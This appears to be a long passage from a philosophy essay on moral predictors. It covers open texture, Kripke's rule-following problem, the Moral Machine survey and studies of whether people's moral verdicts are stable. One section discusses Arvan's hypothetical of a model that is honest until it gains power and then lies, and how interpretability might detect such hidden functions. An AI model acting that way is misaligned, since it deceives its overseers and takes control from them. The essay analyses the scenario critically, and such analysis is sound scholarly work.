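If that is right, the labels in a training set may capture one stage of a continuing negotiation. But the robot example does not show that the moral question is open, since most viewers presumably agree that the robot should have saved the child. Arvan considers the objection that the robot merely had the wrong principle, and replies that any principle read strictly would produce verdicts most people reject. However, people can reject those verdicts only if they have fairly definite views about the cases. It may be clear how a concept applies in nearly every case even if no strict rule can capture it.

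Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what people think, have a different objection. If "good" works like the name of a natural kind, such as "gold", moral inquiry might settle cases that past use leaves open. Many philosophers exempt such names from open texture. On their view, "gold" always referred to whatever real samples have in common, even before chemists defined gold by its atomic number. Future scientists could then settle what to say about Waismann's strange substance.

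Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenge this view with a thought experiment about a planet where people use "good" to guide their choices, as people on Earth do, but where a different property governs their use of the word. If "good" worked like "gold", a visitor from Earth and a local who argued about whether lying is good would be talking about different things. Yet their disagreement seems real. *Good on Twin Earth* treats this as a serious challenge, but ultimately a mistaken one. The dispute matters less for moral predictors than for ethics, because predictors aim to give the verdict people would give, and they shouldn't be expected to learn from people's judgments a moral fact that nobody has noticed.

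Introducing new terms does not always settle a moral question. Once doctors distinguish genetic from gestational mothers, there is no point in asking who the real mother is. But if lawyers distinguished "consent to playback" from "consent to synthesis", the actor could still ask whether the studio had wronged her. People might also agree that it had wronged her while splitting evenly over whether she had consented, so open texture in a thick concept does not automatically leave the overall verdict open.

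### Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke published a much more radical argument in 1982, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some number will serve for any speaker. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

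x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

She can point to her past answers, but all of them fit quus too. She may say she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, as an operation that matches counting only for heaps below a certain size. If she mentions a picture or feeling that came to mind whenever she added, the sceptic can ask what ties it to addition rather than quus. Any rule she gives for interpreting it will need interpreting too.

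According to the sceptic, even someone who knew everything about her past behavior and her mind would find nothing that made addition the function she meant, so the problem is not just that she cannot know which one it was. The same argument works for "cruel". An invented word, "cruel-until-2040", could apply to cruel acts before 2040 and to kind ones afterwards. Everything anyone has so far called cruel fits both words.

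*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this argument to language models, which learn from finitely many past uses of words. It accepts that past use can explain why a model behaves correctly on cases close to its training data, but denies that past use can justify extending a word's meaning to an unlimited range of cases. People also learn words from finitely many examples, so the sceptic's argument gives no reason to think that their concepts are more determinate than a model's.

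Kripke's sceptical problem goes further than the problem with the harm and promise rules. A developer can make progress with those two rules by asking about the unwatered plants, because the answer separates them. But Kripke's sceptic can accept that answer and immediately produce another rule that fits it.

This scepticism also goes much further than open texture. The sceptic says that nothing fixes any application of a word. Waismann and Hart thought that most applications are fixed and some are not, and the idea of a penumbra makes little sense without a core. Hart criticised the American lawyers known as legal realists for missing this. According to notes from Pomona College, a law can be unclear in some applications without being unclear in most, and people follow most laws without difficulty.

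Kripke's argument is poor evidence that a particular moral question is open, because it would make "Is it cruel to burn a cat for fun?" just as open as the question about the actor's voice. It also cannot explain why five predictors agree with people on most test cases but disagree with each other about the car.

### What is there for a model to miss?

One answer to the sceptic is that the woman meant addition because she was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke raised several objections. Some numbers are so large that she would die before she could add them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and a theory that bases her meaning on her dispositions would count those mistakes as correct. And what she would say is not the same as what she ought to say. Defenders reply that her meaning depends on what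 she would say under ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. But they then have to describe those conditions without defining them as the ones in which she adds correctly.

If this dispositional answer is right, a model can fail to capture a determinate concept wherever people who judged carefully would agree, even if nobody has yet asked them. The answer suits moral predictors because they predict the verdicts people are disposed to give. But it makes open texture harder to recognise, because people would say *something* about a gigantic cat if a survey required it. If 80% said "cat", the dispositional answer suggests that the concept already covered the animal, while Waismann could say that the respondents had just extended it.

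A second answer is that a community's practice sets the standard for using a concept correctly. A child who says that 68 + 57 is 5 is wrong because other people who use "plus", and who learned to use it in the same way, would correct the child. A model can then get a concept wrong to the extent that a community has a stable practice of agreeing and correcting one another, but it cannot be wrong about cases the practice has never reached. This account makes it hard for a whole community to be wrong, and moral reformers have often thought that theirs was. That problem matters more if somebody relies on the model to find out what is right than if the model only has to predict what people would say.

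Some philosophers have developed the communal answer into an account of how to align AI with human purposes. They point out that people also misunderstand one another's instructions, but that shared training and life in groups lead them to use rules in similar ways. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined teaching someone to apply the formula y = x² only for steps below 100. If the teacher doesn't mind what the pupil does from step 100 onward, the teaching doesn't determine what the pupil should do there. These philosophers argue that machines follow instructions mechanically, without the psychological, social and cultural influences that keep people's interpretations similar. More precise instructions help but always leave gaps, so on this account developers should also train machines on how people actually use the rules.

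The first question about a hard moral case is whether what people were taught about the concept covers it. If it doesn't, copying their practice more closely will not produce an answer. Because the account judges understanding by performance and not by inner states, it also gives a developer no reason to prefer one of several predictors that have performed equally well so far.

Kripke attributed a third answer to Wittgenstein, and called it a sceptical solution because it accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact makes it true that the woman meant addition. People may still say that she means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, and saying so is useful when a shopkeeper has to decide whether to trust her with the till. Likewise, "this model understands cruelty" would express people's acceptance of how the model uses the word, rather than describe a hidden property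 of the model. They can withdraw that acceptance if the model calls burning a cat kind. Where people themselves have no agreed response to a case, they have no standard for accepting or rejecting the model's answer. Someone who accepts the sceptic's conclusion but not the rest of this solution has to say that there is never any concept for a predictor to miss, even if it gets every clear case wrong.

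All of these answers except outright scepticism leave a developer still asking whether people agree on a case, or would agree after careful thought. If they would not, the developer needs a further argument, such as the realist's, to count a model's verdict as a failure to grasp their shared concept.

### Can anyone tell what a model has learned?

Arvan uses a sceptical argument of this kind against AI safety research. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All the evidence available before that date fits both functions. The date has passed without any model taking power, but the same problem arises with any later date.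 Arvan argues that nobody can reliably tell whether a model is aligned, because there are always infinitely many such functions and tests of a model's outputs or inner workings cover only a tiny part of the situations it could meet. In an academic version of the argument, Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

That last step does not follow from the number of possible functions. Suppose a researcher begins by giving the honest function a probability of 1/2. The researcher then divides the other half among infinitely many rivals, giving "lie from day 1 onward" a probability of 1/4, "lie from day 2 onward" 1/8, and so on. After N days of honest answers, the surviving rivals have a total probability of 1/2^(N+1), and the probability of the honest function is

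(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2^(N+1))

After ten days this is about 99.9%, although infinitely many rivals remain. The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and a researcher with reason to suspect deception should choose different ones. The ten days also provide no evidence about a model that would lie only after gaining power, because that situation never came up. Arvan is right that tests alone cannot rule out such a model, but counting functions does not show that one is likely.

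The argument also applies to people. A friend who has been honest for thirty years might have been following the rule "be honest until tomorrow". Arvan accepts something like this consequence and proposes to manage AI systems as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But those practices also rely on predictions. A legislator who expects the threat of a fine to change someone's behavior assumes that the person will respond to fines tomorrow much as people did yesterday.

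Researchers can also look inside a model. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a visitor who keeps quiet in a cemetery. The visitor may be following a rule of reverence, or may just have a sore throat. Silence fits both explanations, but a doctor could examine the throat. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) discusses a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers fit both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. The paper uses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, in which knowing a rule depends on the causal structure that produces the answers. If disabling the part of the network that responds to ears ruins its performance, but disabling the part that responds to pupils makes no difference, that is good evidence that the network was using the ears.

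*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for making this kind of research a central aim of AI development, but lists mismatches between a network's representations and human concepts among its difficulties. Arvan objects that researchers observe the inner workings, too, under only a few conditions. Kripke's sceptic probably cannot be fully answered, since Kripke argued that even a machine's design does not settle which function it computes. A real machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to do. But a developer can get evidence about whether a predictor relies on harm or on broken promises without answering the sceptic, by testing altered versions of a case or experimenting on the network.

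## What did the Moral Machine show about human disagreement?

The Moral Machine is the largest survey of whether people agree about cases like the car with failed brakes. The website opened in June 2016 and showed visitors accidents that a driverless car could not avoid. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions there, according to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018).

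Each dilemma consisted of two pictures, one in which the car stayed on course and killed one group, and one in which it swerved and killed another. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture.

A Moral Machine session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans and pets, more and fewer characters, young and old, women and men, fit and large people, and high and low social status. The thirteenth was random. The program also varied three other factors: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This brought the total to nine factors.

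The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and most of those who filled in a survey about themselves were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues re-weighted the American answers to match official population data, the preferences kept their direction and order, except for a weak one between pedestrians and passengers. Re-weighting can correct for sex, age, income and education, but not for other differences between people who chose to take part and those who didn't.

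Forty million decisions are too few to give the vote share for every dilemma, because the program could generate about 26 million dilemmas, not counting the random ones. The formulas in the supplement by Awad and colleagues imply about 14,000 dilemmas for the contrast between women and men, or more than 400 answers each on average. For the contrast between more and fewer characters, they imply 21 million dilemmas, with fewer than one answer for every three dilemmas. This second group includes the case of a car that must kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger, although simple dilemmas like this came up far more often than complicated ones.

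### What an average preference can hide

The researchers got around this by averaging over many dilemmas. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is standard in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between options that differ in several respects at once. For age, it is

AMCE = average over the other factors of [P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)]

Here P(spared | young) is the probability that respondents spare a group if it is young. The AMCE runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means age makes no difference on average.

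Suppose 100 people judge two dilemmas, each between a child and an elderly man:

| | Spare the child | Spare the elderly man |
|---|---|---|
| The car is heading for the elderly man | 97 | 3 |
| The car is heading for the child | 53 | 47 |

On average, 75% spare the child and 25% spare the man, so the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers also give an effect for inaction. 97 people let the car stay on course in the first dilemma and 47 in the second, an average of 72% against 28% for swerving, so this effect is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. Respondents are almost evenly divided in the second dilemma, although anyone who saw only the 0.50 would expect a clear majority for the child in both.

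Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, allowed for this when they modelled the real decisions. In their model, the value of each side is the sum of its characters' values, reduced if saving that side requires the car to swerve. So the predicted vote share for the same two people depends on which of them the car is heading for.

An average can also hide two opposed groups. An AMCE of 0.50 could come from a population in which everyone spares the young in three dilemmas out of four and lets other factors decide the rest, or from one in which three quarters of people always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old. An AMCE of zero fits both indifference and a population split evenly between opposite preferences.

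The usual way to look for such camps is to divide the respondents into subgroups and calculate the effects in each, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does in a study of opinions on regulation. Awad and colleagues did this for age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, using 492,921 visitors who had completed the survey. Every subgroup had the same nine preferences, although their strength varied. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, and women did so more. (Language models told to answer as a member of one of these groups sometimes reversed a preference, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*.)

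This rules out opposed camps that follow those six traits, but not other camps. People who would always spare the old, for example, might be equally common among rich and poor, or among believers and atheists. The researchers also couldn't check whether individuals would give the same verdict again, because there were so many possible dilemmas that a visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice.

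### Strong, weak and regional preferences

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for youth was 0.49. Each age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so about 75% of answers spared the younger group. The weakest preference was for inaction, with an AMCE of 0.06, which means about 53% of answers chose staying on course and 47% chose swerving. Visitors had a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The effects for women, fit people and people of higher status were clear but smaller than the effect for youth.

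These numbers depend partly on which groups the program paired. The main analysis left out dilemmas where gender gives no reason to choose either group, such as those between two groups of women. According to an estimate in the supplement, the measured effect of gender would have been half as large if such dilemmas had made up half the total, even with everyone's opinions unchanged.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar scores on the nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places France once governed. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and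 stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Countries that differed more from the United States in culture also tended to differ more from it in their preferences (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries).

The scores behind these clusters measure only how far a country lies above or below the average country, so regions in different clusters need not hold opposite views. When the researchers plotted the preference for the young against how individualistic a country is, most countries fell between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which correspond to majorities of about 70% and 80%. A predictor trained only on Japanese answers and another trained only on French ones would predict different vote shares, but probably the same majority choice in most dilemmas about age.

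### A third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should treat everyone alike. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the lack of this option created the apparent preference for some kinds of people over others. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program driverless cars, with each question covering one factor. A random half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

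The two-option version closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, so the difference in method does not explain why answers changed when respondents could also choose equal treatment. When they had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

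People may have liked the third option because it didn't mention killing, so a second study, with 843 Americans, reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 people chose between two cars. Both took account of features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, but only one also considered age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9% of participants.

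Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agreed in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the method affects the result, but they thought the first study's wording had made equality too attractive. The same policy could also be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the second study's milder change of wording had lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also pointed out that visitors who thought age should not matter could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

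Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session. There was one for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender and fitness was equal treatment, but for age most people favored the young. Visitors had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the status slider they asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the dilemmas revealed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

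The slider results are stronger evidence of support for equality than of opposition to it. Each slider started at a preference estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so people who wanted equality often had to move it to the middle. Some of those who left the age slider on the side favoring the young may have just accepted the starting position. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they counted only people who moved the slider, but the starting position can also influence where people stop.

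### Why equal treatment is not indecision

Suppose a car must hit either a man or a woman. Of 100 survey respondents, 90 firmly believe the car should ignore gender, and the other ten would save the woman. If the survey only offers "save the man" and "save the woman", and the 90 choose at random, about 55 people will choose the woman and 45 the man. A researcher would record a hard case, although 90 of the 100 agree that gender should not matter. A third option to ignore gender would make that agreement obvious.

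A person who chooses equal treatment has a definite view that the car should favour neither women nor men, whereas an undecided person has not ruled out either preference. Training on the two-button answers would lose this view, even with more data or with soft labels in place of majority ones, because the predictor would learn only which button these people press when neither expresses their opinion.

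Forcing a choice can also produce misleading agreement. In Bigman and Gray's two-option version, 87.7% of people saved women, but most of them probably didn't think gender should matter. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, and nearly everyone in the other group thought it shouldn't matter. A predictor that gave "save the woman" as its answer with high confidence would match the first group's answers but probably misrepresent the views of most of its members.

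Some people may pick a third option to avoid a painful choice, and neither of the first two studies included an "I don't know" answer. In the study with the two cars, there were only two policies, so people couldn't pick the one that ignored personal features just to avoid choosing. Nine in ten still preferred that policy.

### Impartiality and the rule for deciding

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) distinguish impartiality from the rule a car uses to decide whom to hit. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define impartiality as not letting certain considerations influence a choice. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, an impartial car must ignore their gender, but it still needs a rule for deciding whether to swerve.

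Several rules are compatible with impartiality, and they lead to different decisions. A car that never intervenes will kill the woman. One that chooses at random gives both people an even chance, and one that alternates does the opposite of what it did last time. Rules may also need to be combined. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, but swerving left kills only the child and swerving right kills only the mother. A rule of inaction would kill both. A rule of saving the most lives would require swerving but allow either direction, and the car could choose between them at random.

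Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas about age, gender and status. Each dilemma offered two ways of favoring someone and one impartial rule. People chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it more often when the rule was inaction (76%) than when it was random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Since the same people answered all nine dilemmas, some must have rejected the impartial option when they disliked its rule. A developer could face the same problem with two predictors that both ignore gender. If they have learned different rules for breaking the tie, one could output "stay" and the other "swerve", and the developer could not tell from those verdicts alone that both ignore gender.

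The results also differ sharply between gender and age. On gender, the impartial option received 89.5% of choices, close to the figures Bigman and Gray found with two other wordings. On age, it received only 41.2%, compared with 77.3% and 61.1% in the earlier studies, and everyone else in the new study chose to save the child. The sample was small and the options differed between studies, but a large majority wanted cars to ignore gender under every wording, while opinion about age was divided and varied with how researchers asked.

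About a quarter of the Moral Machine's answers on age spared the older group, but many of these may have come from people who thought age should not count. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, where people could also choose impartiality, 41% did so and hardly anyone wanted to favor the old. If that 41% had been forced to choose between the child and the elderly person, and had chosen at random, about 79% of all answers would have spared the child and 21% the elderly person, which is not far from the Moral Machine's 75 to 25.

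### Can these answers be a standard of correct judgment?

Some researchers use the Moral Machine to grade models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calculates a model's nine AMCEs and measures their distance from the human ones. A short distance shows that the model's average preferences are similar to the visitors'. The model may still disagree with most visitors about particular dilemmas, because different sets of answers can have the same average.

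LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, object to treating such a score as a measure of how ethical a system is. The data describe what people say they want a car to do, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a car on the Moral Machine's answers, gets a high score and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The company has shown only that its car agrees more closely with a survey.

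LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark needs correct answers, and that moral dilemmas have none "by design". Philosophers invented the trolley problem to expose tensions between theories and between intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. A utilitarian would do both, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push the man and might also refuse to divert the trolley. The argument goes a little too far, since a dilemma that divides two theories may still have a right answer if one of the theories is true. But they need only the weaker point that nobody can assume that a right answer exists or that a majority has found it.

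An earlier paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), warned that respondents might be expressing personal desires and prejudices rather than values such as equality and justice. The results on social status are a good example, because visitors asked for equal treatment when they had the chance. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving also rejected distinctions based on personal features such as age. A car that reproduced the Moral Machine's preferences perfectly would therefore violate the commission's rules. Awad and colleagues discuss this conflict and say that policymakers need not follow public opinion. However, LaCroix and Luccioni note that some of the same researchers have used the data to propose a system in which votes decide what a machine should do.

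Most of these objections do not apply to a developer who only wants to predict human verdicts. The answers are a reasonable standard for that purpose as long as the developer accurately describes them as the choices of self-selected visitors who had two options. A developer who wants to know what policy people would endorse needs data that include the option of equal treatment.

The answers can also help psychologists discover patterns in moral judgment. By comparing simple theories with a neural network fitted to about 15 million of the decisions, Agrawal and colleagues identified three patterns, including a tendency to dehumanise criminals, and confirmed them in new experiments. These experiments were a useful check because some of the original data looked unreliable. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and more than 99% of 649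 respondents were recorded as letting the car kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues treated this as noise because both their theory and the network predicted that most respondents would save the humans.

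## Are individual people settled in their own verdicts?

The Moral Machine's data could not show whether each visitor would give the same verdict again, which matters for prediction. Suppose a group splits evenly over the car with failed brakes. If each person always gives the same verdict, a predictor that knows who is answering could be right every time, but that knowledge wouldn't help if everyone were in effect tossing a coin.

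### The same two patients, again and again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested which group real people resemble by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant was supposed to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a person made their more common choice. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, with a response instability of 20%.

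The first study had 19 participants after exclusions. The second had 52 and showed each repeated pair twice per session. Three of its repeated pairs were easy: more than 99% of all answers favored the same patient, and individuals hardly ever changed theirs. On the three contested pairs, average instability was between 12% and 14%. It was 10% on the one pair in the first study that really divided people. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, which is wider than these results.)

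In one of the contested pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life and had waited five years, while patient B would gain twenty and had waited three. They also differed in weight, how much they could work afterwards and whether an elderly relative depended on them. A received 52.9% of the answers and B 47.1%, yet the average instability was only 13.6%.

That figure needs a benchmark. A person who tosses a fair coin every time will depart from his or her own most frequent answer less than half the time, because the most frequent answer is whichever side happens to come up more often. Ten tosses are more likely to split 6 to 4 than 5 to 5, for example, and a 6 to 4 split counts as an instability of only 40%. For an even number of answers *n*, the average for a coin-tosser is

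expected instability = ½ × [1 − C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2ⁿ]

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of sequences with equally many heads and tails. This gives 34% for six answers, 38% for ten and 41% for twenty, the most that anyone in the second study could give on one pair. The observed 13.6% is about a third of that, so the near-even split came mainly from people who leaned in opposite directions.

The average instability of 13.6% covers wide differences between people. Fifteen people gave the same answer every time and another fifteen were at least 90% stable, but eight chose their favorite less than 70% of the time, as most people would if they answered by tossing a coin. This distribution lies between two extremes that would produce the same average: everyone choosing their favorite about 86% of the time, or a third of people answering at random while the rest never change their answer. A soft label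 of 0.53 is accurate for the group but badly wrong for most of its members. People who were stable on one pair were also not always stable on the others, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six.

Close calls seem to explain the changes better than haste or slips of the mouse. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. People tended to be more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Haste seems an unlikely cause because, on the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. Slips of the mouse are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

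Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. When the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules without exception, two models of the same participant agreed on only 89% of pairs. So roughly half of the disagreement between two models of the same person might have appeared even if that person had never wavered. Sixty answers are too few to determine which rule a person is using, so a model can be underspecified even when it is trained on a single person's answers.

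### More people and sharper conflicts

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version. It analyses responses from 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions. Their verdicts may well be steadier than those of the people who dropped out. Six pairs appeared twice per session, so each person judged each of these pairs six to ten times.

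The researchers varied how strongly the features conflicted. In two of the six pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the other four, the features were evenly divided, two against two or four against four. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was clearly higher on the evenly divided pairs. Even 20% is far below the 34% to 38% that coin-tossing would produce.

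Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often on close calls. Their evidence is cleaner because they estimated each person's weights using only the pairs that were not repeated, while Boerstler and colleagues had used all of the person's answers, including the ones whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues also found that people who relied on more features changed their answers more often.

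### Killing one to save five

Kidney allocation might be unusual, since most people have never thought about it. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, mostly British, about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. About 5% moved onto the midpoint, labelled "Neither", and about as many moved off it.

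The reversal rate depended on the dilemma. When a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, 8% of people reversed their verdict. The highest rate, 20%, was for a case in which a visitor can redirect poisonous gas leaking into a room with five workers into a room with one (Rehren 2020, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*). Overall, 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts.

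Someone with an instability of 14%, meaning they depart from their usual answer 14% of the time, will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). With a reversal rate of 14%, verdicts on these dilemmas were therefore probably somewhat steadier than verdicts on the contested kidney pairs, although the midpoint makes an exact comparison impossible. Someone choosing between two options by tossing a coin would have reversed half the time.

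### Letting people decline to choose

In the kidney studies described so far, participants had to pick a patient, as the Moral Machine's visitors had to pick a group. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 62 people a third button, "flip a coin", and compared them with 60 people who had only two. The first group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. (Language models rarely choose the coin when they have the option, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

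Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the wrong result. On one question, 35 of the 62 people wanted to flip a coin, 22 chose the first patient and five chose the second. Splitting the 35 evenly would give the first patient about 64% of the vote. In the group that had to choose, the first patient received 54 of 60 votes, or 90%. If the two groups were alike, nearly everyone who asked for the coin would have chosen the first patient when forced.

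McElfresh and colleagues describe a simpler case. Two patients who need a kidney are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Evidently they notice the difference and will use it if they must, but don't think it should decide who gets the kidney. So a person can give the same answer every time they are asked and still not endorse it.

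A second experiment looked at why people decline to choose. The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best model had people flipping when the two patients were close in value for 29 participants, when both patients had a strong claim for 22, and when the patients were far apart in value for 11. A model in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect was best for nobody. These classifications are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but they are evidence against treating every coin flip as a tie.

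Some people may also think flipping a coin is the right answer because it gives both patients an equal chance. Someone who firmly believes in lotteries is as decided as someone who wants a car to ignore gender.

### Noise, a change of mind or an open case

People who change their answers may have a settled ranking that they sometimes fail to apply, or they may have changed their minds. The concept may also leave the case open, so that there is nothing for them to be settled about. The stability score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it ignores the order of the answers. A person who answers A, A, A, A, B, B and another who answers A, B, A, A, B, A both have an instability of one third, but only the first seems to have changed their mind.

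If people reverse a verdict because they have changed their minds, the new verdict should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked this by asking 241 participants a third time. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high when the person had already reversed between the first and second. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals, so most reversals probably did not come from reconsidering the dilemmas.

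The kidney data show some signs of gradual change. If people were only making random errors around a fixed ranking, models trained on two of their sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions were two days or ten days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.12). They also found that many people whose answers were fairly stable relied on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. As the researchers point out, choices alone cannot show which, and a developer would want to update a model for the first kind of change but not the second.

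Someone with a settled ranking who places patient A above B and B above C should also place A above C, a property called transitivity. Because people's choices vary, researchers have to test for transitivity statistically. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe two established tests. One assumes that the person has a single ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option more often than not. The other lets the ranking vary from one occasion to the next, as long as it is transitive each time.

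Suppose a woman chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. No single ranking fits, because her preferences run in a circle, but a mixture of rankings does. If each figure were 70%, no mixture would fit either. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the percentages from a mixture cannot add up to more than 200, and three figures of 70% add up to 210.

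*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applied tests of both kinds to the moral choices of 28 people, and everyone's choices were consistent with both. This is some support for a settled ranking with noise. But a stricter version of that model, which allowed only a low rate of errors, fitted poorly, and a statistical comparison favored rankings that vary. Even a person who picked a ranking at random on every occasion would pass the second test, because they would choose each option in a pair half the time.

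We would expect a person's ranking to vary if they feel the pull of two principles and weigh them differently on different days. The variation is also compatible with an open case. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can reverse completely when the task changes, and suggests that people sometimes construct them on the spot. If so, people's answers may be steady partly because researchers kept asking in the same way.

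People's own understanding of their moral doubts offers limited support for the open reading. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, asked people what it means to be unsure about a moral question. In one study, most described it as ambivalence. In another, which distinguished the alternatives more clearly, more than two thirds of the answers described it as uncertainty about one's own values or those of one's culture. The most common aim in resolving it was to learn about oneself and one's own views. This suggests that many people who waver expect to find an answer, if only about what they value. They could be mistaken about that, and their answers are weak evidence about whether the word "should" settles the case.

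For most people, on most of the cases tested so far, noise around a fairly settled view explains the data best. It explains why departures from that view are much rarer than coin-tossing would produce, why they cluster on close calls and why they tend not to last. It is less convincing for the minority whose answers vary almost as much as coin flips would. To get better data on them, a study would need to repeat its questions and offer more than two answers. Boerstler and Keswani repeated their questions but offered only two answers, and McElfresh offered a third but asked each question only once.

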